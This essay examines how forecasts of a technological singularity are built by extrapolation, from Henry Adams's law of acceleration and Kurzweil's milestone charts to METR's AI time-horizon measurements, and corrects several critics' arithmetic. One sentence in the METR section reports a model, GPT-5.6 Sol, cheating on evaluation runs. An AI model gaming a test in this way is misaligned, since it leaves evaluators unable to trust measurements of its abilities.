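# How Philosophers and Historians of Technology Assess Forecasts of a Technological Singularity Made by Extrapolation

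## What is a singularity forecast, and what does it extrapolate?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes human life so quickly or deeply that past experience is no longer a guide. A singularity forecast is a claim that technological change will accelerate until it reaches such a point. It usually includes a date, and the best-known one, about 2045, comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Many forecasters arrive at their dates by extrapolation, extending a pattern in past data beyond the period the data cover.

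Forecasts that extrapolate accelerating progress predate the term "technological singularity". In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) retell the episode in *Making AI Inevitable*, partly because most accounts of the singularity leave Adams out.

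### Three ideas with one name

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, which recalled a conversation between the two mathematicians about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark is one sentence in a long memoir, and it records an impression of accelerating change, with no date or data. Ulam also mentions that von Neumann formed his expectations about politics from an enormous knowledge of history, by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematician's term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first known. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

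Kurzweil turned this impression into what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), a published exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, he wrote that technology, "particularly the pace of technological change, advances (at least) exponentially, not linearly", and had done so since technology began. The idea is that each technology helps to build the next. Any single technology reaches its limits, but as Fisher and Severini explain his view, a faster-improving one then replaces it, and technology as a whole keeps advancing exponentially until human and artificial intelligence fuse in the mid-2040s.

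In the same exchange, Kurzweil wrote that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles about every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring progress worth some 20,000 years at the present pace. Crediting each decade with the rate it reaches at its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate instead rises smoothly through each decade, the total is nearer 15,000. Both totals depend on the assumption that the rate will double ten more times.

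Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, instead used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. He also complained that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

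Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded". He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window he based largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. So Vinge extrapolated up to the singularity but held that nobody could extrapolate past it. Kurzweil does describe what comes after it, with intelligence spreading out from Earth until it saturates the universe.

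The origin of the word "singularity" matters less, though people have argued about that too. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Amnon Eden (2016) traces it to black holes rather than to mathematics. That fits Vinge's use of the word but fits von Neumann's less well, since "essential singularity" is a standard term in the theory of complex functions.

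The third idea is the intelligence explosion, which comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's argument does not extrapolate from a curve. If chips stopped improving, that might delay his machine, but it would not weaken his reasoning about what the machine could do, and another decade of improvement would not confirm that reasoning.

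A person can expect superhuman machine intelligence without expecting runaway growth in intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years but argued that no such growth would follow.

### What a curve can contribute

Despite these differences, singularity hypotheses share a structure. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the analytic philosopher David Thorstad (2024) takes this structure from a 2012 collection edited by Eden and others. Each hypothesis specifies a quantity and claims that it will undergo accelerated growth, leading to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad examines the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines.

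Extrapolation can supply at most the claim about growth.

A forecaster has to choose a quantity to extrapolate before drawing a curve. Eden lists the very different quantities that authors have chosen: intelligence, computations per second for a fixed sum of money, the growth rate of the economy, total output of goods and services, the energy that flows through a system per unit of mass, and the spacing of evolutionary milestones. A curve that closely fits computations per dollar is no reason to treat that ratio as a measure of technology as a whole, let alone of intelligence.

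An extrapolated curve only gives a number for some future year. To conclude that there will be a break with the past, and that human affairs will be unrecognizable by that year, a forecaster also needs a premise about how the growth will affect people. Dertouzos disputed this premise in Kurzweil's forecast. He granted that the number of transistors on a chip had grown and would keep growing for a while, but denied that anything exponential followed for their users, whose needs for food, shelter and company had not changed in thousands of years. The physicist Eric Chaisson separates the trend from the break more clearly. Eden reports that Chaisson accepts both the acceleration and the coming of superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank superintelligence above the earlier emergence of other complex systems.

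Advocates have proposed thresholds for how much growth a break would take. Thorstad quotes the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who require general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Both thresholds are judgments about what intelligence of a given degree could do and don't come from a trend line, so someone could accept every data point in Kurzweil's books and still dispute them.

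### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

The claim about growth is itself ambiguous, because "accelerating" covers several kinds of curve with very different futures.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years follows the formula x(t) = 2^(t/10), with t in years.

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
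| Gain over the decade | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Gain in percent | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Whether this counts as acceleration depends on how growth is measured. The quantity gains more each decade in absolute terms, but its relative growth rate, the measure economists usually use, stays constant. Thorstad points out that exponential growth counts as accelerating only in the absolute sense, which is the weaker one. Walsh makes a related objection that intelligence has no agreed unit, and that exponential growth in it becomes a straight line when measured on a logarithmic scale.

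In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Walsh's example is 1/(1 − t), which has a mathematical singularity at t = 1. Rescaling time to put the singularity in year 20 gives x(t) = 1/(1 − t/20).

| Year | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | infinite |
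| Years for the last doubling | – | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | – |

The first doubling takes ten years, as in the exponential table, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into twenty years. An exponential such as 2^(t/10) has a finite value and a finite slope at every date, so it has no mathematical singularity. It also has no special point at which it "takes off", because every decade in the first table is a scaled-up copy of the one before.

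Kurzweil sometimes claims growth faster than exponential. In his exchange with Dertouzos he speaks of "(at least) double exponential growth", in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. An example is 2^(2^t), which equals 2, 4, 16 and 256 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The doubling times shrink, but their sum is still infinite, so this curve also stays finite at every date. Neither formula makes 2045 a special date. To get a date, the forecaster has to add a threshold, a level of the quantity at which human affairs are expected to change, and that brings the argument back to the break.

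The pace depends heavily on the curve. By Thorstad's figures, intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would need 20 years. In a hyperbolic model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 and the same early doubling time of about ten years, the formula is x(t) = 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t/10)).

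| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

For the first thirty years the rows differ by at most about 6 percent, which noise in real data could easily hide. By year 100 they differ by a factor of eleven. World population shows how extrapolating from early data can go wrong. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a well-known 1960 model, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted population growth with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. The 2019 United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. When a formula yields an infinite number of people, it is sensible to conclude that it stops applying sometime before that date, but we can't work out when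 from the formula alone.

### Who disputes the inference

Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt to it, underlies many singularity forecasts. Fisher and Severini find it in *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. They argue that Suleyman sometimes explains exponential growth by demand, costs and incentives, but at other times treats it as a property of technology itself. Vinge gives a social reason for his determinist-sounding claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argues that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country that forbade it would merely hand it to someone else. Showing that technology has no logic of its own does not answer this argument.

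Determinism is a familiar topic in both the philosophy and the history of technology. Philosophers of technology ask what technology is, how tools and systems shape what people can do and come to value, and who is responsible for the results. Historians of technology study how particular devices and systems came about, and who paid for, used, repaired and abandoned them. Many scholars in both fields distrust determinism because their case studies contain many choices that could have gone differently.

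Much of the direct criticism of singularity forecasts comes from outside the philosophy and history of technology, from economists, physicists, AI researchers and analytic philosophers. Fisher and Severini, political scientists themselves, partly blame this on the humanities and social sciences, which have long dismissed questions about technology over the very long run. They divide participants in the debate over whether AI will transform society into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and distinguish a strong and a weak form of each position.

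| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Suleyman) | It is likely, provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Long-range forecasts of technology are meaningless, or a poor use of effort (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | Such forecasts are legitimate, but the forecasters use the wrong growth rate or the wrong model (the S-curve forecaster Theodore Modis) |

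The bottom right-hand cell is the most useful part of this scheme. Modis extrapolates as readily as Kurzweil does, and according to Kurzweil they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. Acemoglu's objection is more fundamental because it would also count against Modis. Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

The scheme fits some critics badly. Walsh expects superhuman machines and a large effect on work and war, which should make him a weak transformationalist, yet he rejects an intelligence explosion. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. Whether AI will transform society is a separate question from whether a curve gives good reason to think so.

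## How are the curves of accelerating change made?

To make a curve, someone has to decide what to count, gather the figures and choose the axes. Those decisions can produce much of the shape that the forecaster then extends. Henry Adams began with coal and ended with the whole history of human thought. Kurzweil plotted lists of historic events. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, times people on a set of tasks and then checks which of those tasks the systems can complete.

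### Adams: from coal to the phases of thought

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams measured progress by coal because people in the nineteenth century already did. By his rough estimate, the power obtained from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of that increase came from better engines, which got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840. The tonnage of coal therefore doubled more slowly, about every 14 or 15 years.

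Adams checked his ten-year doubling period against ocean steamers. In 1905 anyone could cross the ocean for a small sum on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower. He halved that number for every ten years back to 1835 and got 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. But 234 is the result of applying the rule (30,000 divided by 2⁷), and Adams cites no engine from 1835 to compare it with.

He had very little evidence beyond coal. He could find no rate of increase for the temperatures that industry used, so he borrowed the ten-year figure for convenience. For the eighteenth century he accepted a doubling period of either 50 or 25 years, because the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". For the human mind he adopted a "formula of squares", in which the force acting on one century is the square of the force acting on the century before, though he said any other formula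 would do as well.

Five years later Adams used a version of this formula to calculate dates in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", dated January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry, in which ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. Adams held that human thought had passed from a Religious Phase to a Mechanical Phase around 1600, the time of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. He supposed that an Electric Phase had begun in 1900 and that an "Ethereal" one would follow. In his scheme, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. Adams also considered that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years. He gave only the final date for that case, but the intermediate dates can be calculated from his rule.

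| Phase | Length in years | Ends | Length if the Mechanical Phase lasts 400 years | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300² = 90,000 | 1600 | 400² = 160,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 | 400 | 2000 |
| Electric | √300 ≈ 17.5 | 1917 | √400 = 20 | 2020 |
| Ethereal | √17.5 ≈ 4 | 1921 | √20 ≈ 4.5 | about 2025 |

The sums are correct, apart from some generous rounding, but Fisher and Severini slightly misinterpret the year 2025. They link it to a "straight line to infinity" that comes from a separate illustration, in which Adams gives successive phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296 and then squares the last to represent the twentieth century. In the calculation of dates, thought reaches the limit of its possibilities in 1921 or 2025. Adams thought an indefinitely long stationary period might follow. He also thought people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising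 as the change of water to vapor.

A more basic defect of the rule is that its answer depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so if Adams had counted in months, the Electric Phase would have ended in 1905 and the Ethereal Phase about eight months later, before he wrote the essay. Counting in decades puts the end of the Ethereal Phase at about 1978. The series also continues past 1921, where Adams ended it only because he had no fifth phase in mind. After the four-year phase, the rule gives phases of about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, and it continues forever with phase lengths approaching one year.

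Henry Adams chose the rule to suit an acceleration he already believed in. He first tried the path of the comet of 1843, which falls toward the sun ever faster and then swings away. He dropped it partly because it accelerated too slowly to match society's power, which by his reckoning had doubled ten times in the nineteenth century alone. The comet's path would also have meant that human progress had already turned back. He was open about all this, writing that a physicist whose arrangement fails to match the facts should try another and assign new values to the variables, but that method is free enough to fit a curve to almost any expectation.

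### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), plots major steps in biological evolution and then in technology, ending with the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time from that event to the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the value by the same factor. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present, so the intervals between events seem to have shrunk steadily for billions of years.

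The same line could appear if list-makers remember recent events better than older ones. Suppose they name as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the nine thousand before that. With one entry for each tenfold step in age, the list looks like this.

| Age of the event in years | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
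| Years until the next event | 90,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 90 | 9 |

The gap is always nine-tenths of the age. More generally, if each event is r times as old as the next, an event of age t is followed by a gap of t(1 − 1/r). Taking logarithms gives log(gap) = log(t) + a constant, which is a straight line with a slope of 1 on Kurzweil's axes. The pattern in this table comes only from how the events were selected. Because age is counted back from the day someone draws up the list, the gaps shrink to nothing on that day, whether that is in 1800 or 2005.

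In the *Washington Monthly*'s *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil about computers but noticed that the chart in Kurzweil's book stopped about 30 years before publication. He extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. In his other examples, the gap was several thousand years ten thousand years ago and a few decades a hundred years ago. In each case, the gap is between a fifth and a half of the time between that date and the present.

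The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, turned Drum's joke into a general objection. He argued that the same graph would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800 if Benjamin Franklin had drawn it that year, and will show it arriving in 3006 if someone draws it then. This is a deduction about such charts, since Kelly doesn't produce a list from Franklin's time. He also treats the growth on the chart as exponential, when it is hyperbolic. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that the rate of events doubles whenever the distance to the present halves. That doubling takes a thousand years between 2,000 and 1,000 years ago but only ten years between 20 and 10 years ago, and the rate becomes infinite at the date of the chart.

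So the chart can't be the source of the steady ten-year doubling that Kurzweil described to Dertouzos. The line doubles over ten years only once, starting 20 years before the line ends.

Kurzweil answered both critics, and he was right about extending the line. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic axis of past time cannot show future dates. To extrapolate, he said, one should put time on an ordinary axis, plot something like the years that telephones, televisions and cell phones took to reach mass use, and check that the technologies behind the trend won't run into a limit. He kept the milestone charts only to show that the pace of change has accelerated in the past. He thus concedes that the charts cannot supply a date. His reply does not weaken the recency objection, because that concerns the past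 part of the line.

He made a better point about thresholds, which is that a smooth curve can have abrupt effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 connected computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 20 million, a step of the same size on a logarithmic plot, and it mattered to far more people. A reader of a later version of Kelly's essay objected along similar lines that the rules of a system can change without its rate changing. In a reply that appears to be his, Kelly agreed and said that such a change could come any day. These points don't depend on a list of milestones, but they do need evidence about what happens when a particular technology reaches a particular level.

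To answer the charge that he had picked events to fit his theory, Kurzweil combined lists from many sources, including encyclopedias and scientists with no stake in it. Combining lists dilutes the bias of any one author, such as a book lover who overrates the printing press, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the authors share. If every list thins out in proportion to the age of the events, the combined list does too, and the plot is still a straight line. Adding lists makes the line smoother, so it looks more like a law.

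The sources may also be less independent than they appear. Theodore Modis, the forecaster who uses S-curves, describes in unusual detail how he compiled such a dataset. For *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he assembled 128 milestones in human history, starting with the domestication of fire. They came from Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer, a list Modis had compiled with a colleague, and 25 entries that ChatGPT supplied and Modis edited. ChatGPT's entries are hardly independent of other people's views about what is important, because it was trained on their writing. Modis also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. The few scientists who contributed individual milestones saw the existing list first and suggested one or two additions each.

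Modis then reduced the 128 events to 14 milestones by sorting them into periods that get longer going back in time and taking the peaks. This step can create the pattern of acceleration by itself, because it forces older milestones to be farther apart. For example, two inventions 500 years apart fall into different periods if they are recent, but into the same period if they are ancient enough.

His measure of complexity adds to the problem. He assumes that all 14 milestones are equally important, and he defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each milestone adds is therefore a constant divided by the gap that follows it, so it rises by definition as the gaps shrink.

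Yet Modis draws a different conclusion from Kurzweil's. He fits a bell-shaped curve to these values, finds that complexity is now near its peak, and expects the next comparable milestone only around 2050 to 2052. The last gap between his milestones, from the internet in the 1990s to AI in 2023, is too long to fit a trend of gaps shrinking toward zero. Change may really have slowed, or the people who compile lists of milestones may wait some decades before calling an event historic. If they leave out recent events out of caution and distant ones because they have been forgotten, any list would show a peak shortly before the date it was compiled.

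At least one person who built such a series, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, has raised this doubt himself. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he noted that breakthroughs in computing seemed to come twice as fast each time: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable design about two centuries later, the theory and first working computers of the 1930s and early 1940s a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990 after another half-century. The next was due by 2015, and the series would converge between 2030 and 2040. He found a similar pattern over 40,000 years of human history, and then asked whether it was "just a by-product of the way humans allocate memory space to past events". In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he proposed a possible rule that describes the habit of selection in the table above: societies and their history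 books may give equal space to stretches of time that get exponentially longer toward the past.

Unlike Kurzweil's line, Schmidhuber's series ends some decades after he wrote it. That gap is too small to see on a scale of 40,000 years, and over the last few entries it depends on one or two debatable choices. Comparing lists from different centuries would be a better test. Recency could not explain the convergence if lists from 1800, 1900 and 2000 all converged on about the same future date, but it would be the obvious explanation if each list converged on the time it was written.

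The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, also questioned which events belong on a single chart. He complained that Kurzweil put the Cambrian explosion of animal life and modern gadgets on one curve as if they were the same kind of thing. A pessimist, he wrote, could cite Sputnik, the Apollo program, the space shuttle and the recent failures of Mars missions as proof that space exploration was inexorably winding down. Lanier considered this extrapolation as meaningless as Kurzweil's. He added that during his childhood, someone could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and the movements of the 1960s as an acceleration of moral progress heading for a singularity around 1969.

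These critics show that the milestone chart would look much the same whether or not change had accelerated, so the chart is not evidence of acceleration. They have not ruled out acceleration.

### Bess's eight-hour century

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, tries to show that Kurzweil's figures lead to nonsense even if one accepts them. Kurzweil holds that the technological achievements of the twentieth century equal 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He expects the same amount of progress again in 14 years, and then again in seven. Bess continues the halving to 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on. After fifteen rounds, less than three decades into the future, as much technological change as occurred in the twentieth century would take about eight hours.

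Bess's arithmetic is nearly right. Fourteen years halved fourteen times is about seven and a half hours, and the fifteen rounds add up to 28 years, not the 27 he gives. He attributes the result to "the nature of exponential trends", but his series is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 28 years.

If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil usually assumes, then the progress made in the t years after 2000 equals (10/ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1) years of progress at the 2000 rate. Setting this expression equal to 20, 40, 60 and so on gives the time at which each 20-year block of progress is complete.

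| Block of 20 years' progress | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 15th | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bess's halving | 14 years | 7 years | 3.5 years | 1.75 years | 7.5 hours | 28 years |
| Rate doubles every ten years | 12.5 years | 6.6 years | 4.5 years | 3.4 years | 11 months | 44 years |

The first two columns show how the mistake came about. Kurzweil's 14 and 7 are close to the correct 12.5 and 6.6, and a reader who sees only 14 and 7 will naturally guess that the next number is 3.5. In the correct series, the later blocks shrink much more slowly, and the series never ends.

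With a ten-year doubling, the pace of progress in 2100 is 1,024 times that of 2000, so a twentieth century's worth of progress takes one week. It doesn't shrink to eight hours until around 2144. Much of Bess's objection still holds after this correction, because readers who found an eight-hour century absurd for 2028 will probably also find it absurd for the later date.

Still, a strange consequence is not a contradiction, and Kurzweil embraces strange consequences. To refute him, Bess needs a reason why the doubling must stop, and he offers the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles rapidly until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. He says the doubling continues for many hundreds of cycles, but a kilogram of uranium contains only about 2⁸¹ atoms, so simple doubling would run out after about 80. The corrected figure strengthens his case, since it shows how quickly doubling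 exhausts even an enormous supply. The example doesn't show how many doublings technology has left, and whether past data can show this is a separate dispute.

Bess does not mention that nobody has measured the unit behind these figures, a "year of progress at the pace of 2000". If the rate had doubled every ten years throughout the twentieth century, the century would amount to 14.4 such years, not 20. Kurzweil could say that the doubling was slower in earlier decades, but no instrument or agreed count exists to check that claim.

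### METR's time horizon

METR's curve starts from a measurement that others can repeat, called the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The system may take much less time, or more.

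METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They used two existing collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and added 66 new short ones, mostly to do with software and AI research. They paid people with relevant expertise to do the tasks. According to a review of the paper, the workers earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

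Next the researchers ran each AI system on each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's summary of the method, *METR Time Horizons*. For each system they fitted a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The chance is usually close to one for tasks of a few seconds and falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. Finally, they plotted the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates, with a logarithmic axis for the horizons and a linear axis for the dates. Kurzweil said one may extend this kind of plot, provided that nothing saturates.

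The recency effect cannot produce this slope, because the curve does not rely on anyone's memory of history and the old systems face tasks with the same human timings as the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. The horizon grew by a factor of 21,600, or 14.4 doublings in seven years, an average of one every 178 days.

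Estimates of the recent pace differ, though all are faster than the long-run average. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced an enlarged set of tasks, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the newer trend as a tenfold increase each year, or a doubling about every 110 days. The post predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of the computing budget.

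Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach one month of full-time work, or 167 hours. Getting there from 12 hours takes 3.8 doublings. The table runs forward from early February 2026 and includes two other starting points, which come from choices METR had to make.

| Doubling time | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 17-fold | 7-fold | 3.6-fold |
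| From 12 hours (50 percent success) | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| From 7.2 hours (50 percent, without public tasks) | March 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| From about 1 hour (80 percent success) | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

The dates run over three years, although every row describes the same system and every column extends the same series.

The second row excludes the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, because they may have been in a system's training data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that excluding them makes little difference to the 50 percent horizon of most systems but cuts that of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent. The cause was the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which METR thinks are probably legitimate. The third row uses an 80 percent success rate, a more natural standard for anyone who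 plans to rely on the work, and assumes that the 80 percent horizon doubles as fast as the 50 percent one.

The human timings are also uncertain. METR estimates that correcting errors in them could lower the best systems' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60 percent cut. A 60 percent cut would delay each date in the first row by four to nine months. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in either direction, and says that it gets worse as systems approach the top of the test. METR therefore sees little point in asking whether a new system is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

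The biggest difficulty for an extrapolation is measuring the most capable systems. To find where a success curve crosses one half, METR needs tasks that the system often fails, and the best systems now fail few of the tasks it has. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It could estimate only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that level were unreliable with the current tasks. A forecast of a 167-hour horizon therefore extends the trend beyond the dates measured and also to tasks about ten times longer than any on which METR trusts its measurements. Cheating also complicates the scoring. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with how it counted runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not regard the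 figures as robust.

Others have since measured different kinds of horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, without a "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning that such models normally write out before answering. Its time horizon under these conditions is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Earlier that year, a forecast from the same kind of trend had predicted horizons above 7 minutes by 2028 and of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The extrapolated dates were therefore several years too late, though Astra came close to the limit of what this test can measure too. The estimate can't be plotted on METR's chart because it comes from different tasks under different conditions.

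A horizon applies to the kind of task it was measured on. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when systems had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. At a constant doubling time, that gap equals five to seven doublings, or 16 months to three and a half years. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

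## Has technological change as a whole accelerated?

Lists of milestones can't show whether change has accelerated, but other evidence might, such as which technologies people saw arrive in their lifetimes, how fast economies grew, or how quickly particular machines improved. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, and David Edgerton, a historian of technology, both examined such evidence. Nordmann thought technological progress had slowed, while Edgerton concluded only that nobody had proved an acceleration.

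### Nordmann's grandmother

Nordmann's *Singular Simplicity* (2008), an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, opens by comparing his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear power, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the information age. He thought that the contraceptive pill had changed culture just as deeply, but that reproductive technology was not improving at an accelerating pace. In his view, little had come of the moon landings, and biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life.

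The comparison favors Nordmann's grandmother because it covers about eighty years of her life and 52 of his, and the inventions of her lifetime had also had longer to spread. He added that deaths from cancer and stroke continued practically unabated. He was wrong about stroke, since the age-adjusted American death rate from it had fallen by more than half since 1970.

The child mortality figure is better evidence than the list, because nobody had to decide which inventions to count. But mortality can't fall below zero. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 children die young. An 80 percent fall saves 160 of them and leaves 40 deaths, so a second 80 percent fall saves only 32. Nordmann's generation could have matched the earlier percentage fall and still have saved far fewer children. The inventions on his list were also not the only cause of the fall in mortality. Clean water and better food contributed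 a good deal, and much of the improvement came before doctors had antibiotics.

Nordmann then argued that intelligent people believe in acceleration because they rely on a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity. The line rises very gradually until about 1750 and then almost vertically. He attributed the upturn to capitalism, an economic system based on growth. New markets and a finer division of labor can raise output without new inventions, so the chart does not measure technological progress.

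Output did accelerate for a very long time. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. In a comment below the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent. By his account, economic output has grown only about exponentially since 1950, so its growth rate stopped rising at about the time Nordmann was born.

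It is harder to say how much of that long acceleration came from invention. Nordmann is right that the chart mixes invention with markets and the division of labor, but he doesn't estimate how much each contributed. The three are hard to separate because so much of the division of labor since 1750 was organized around new machines. Kurzweil's case rests at least as much on computing as on this chart.

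In the last step of his essay, Nordmann grants for the sake of argument that innovation has accelerated, but objects that forecasters apply one industry's growth curve to others. Moore's law described semiconductors well, partly because the industry adopted it as a plan. Forecasters then assume the same growth in nanotechnology, biotechnology and the sciences of the mind. Nordmann says that such a forecast "extrapolates an extrapolation", and gives predictions about blood tests and brain–computer interfaces as examples.

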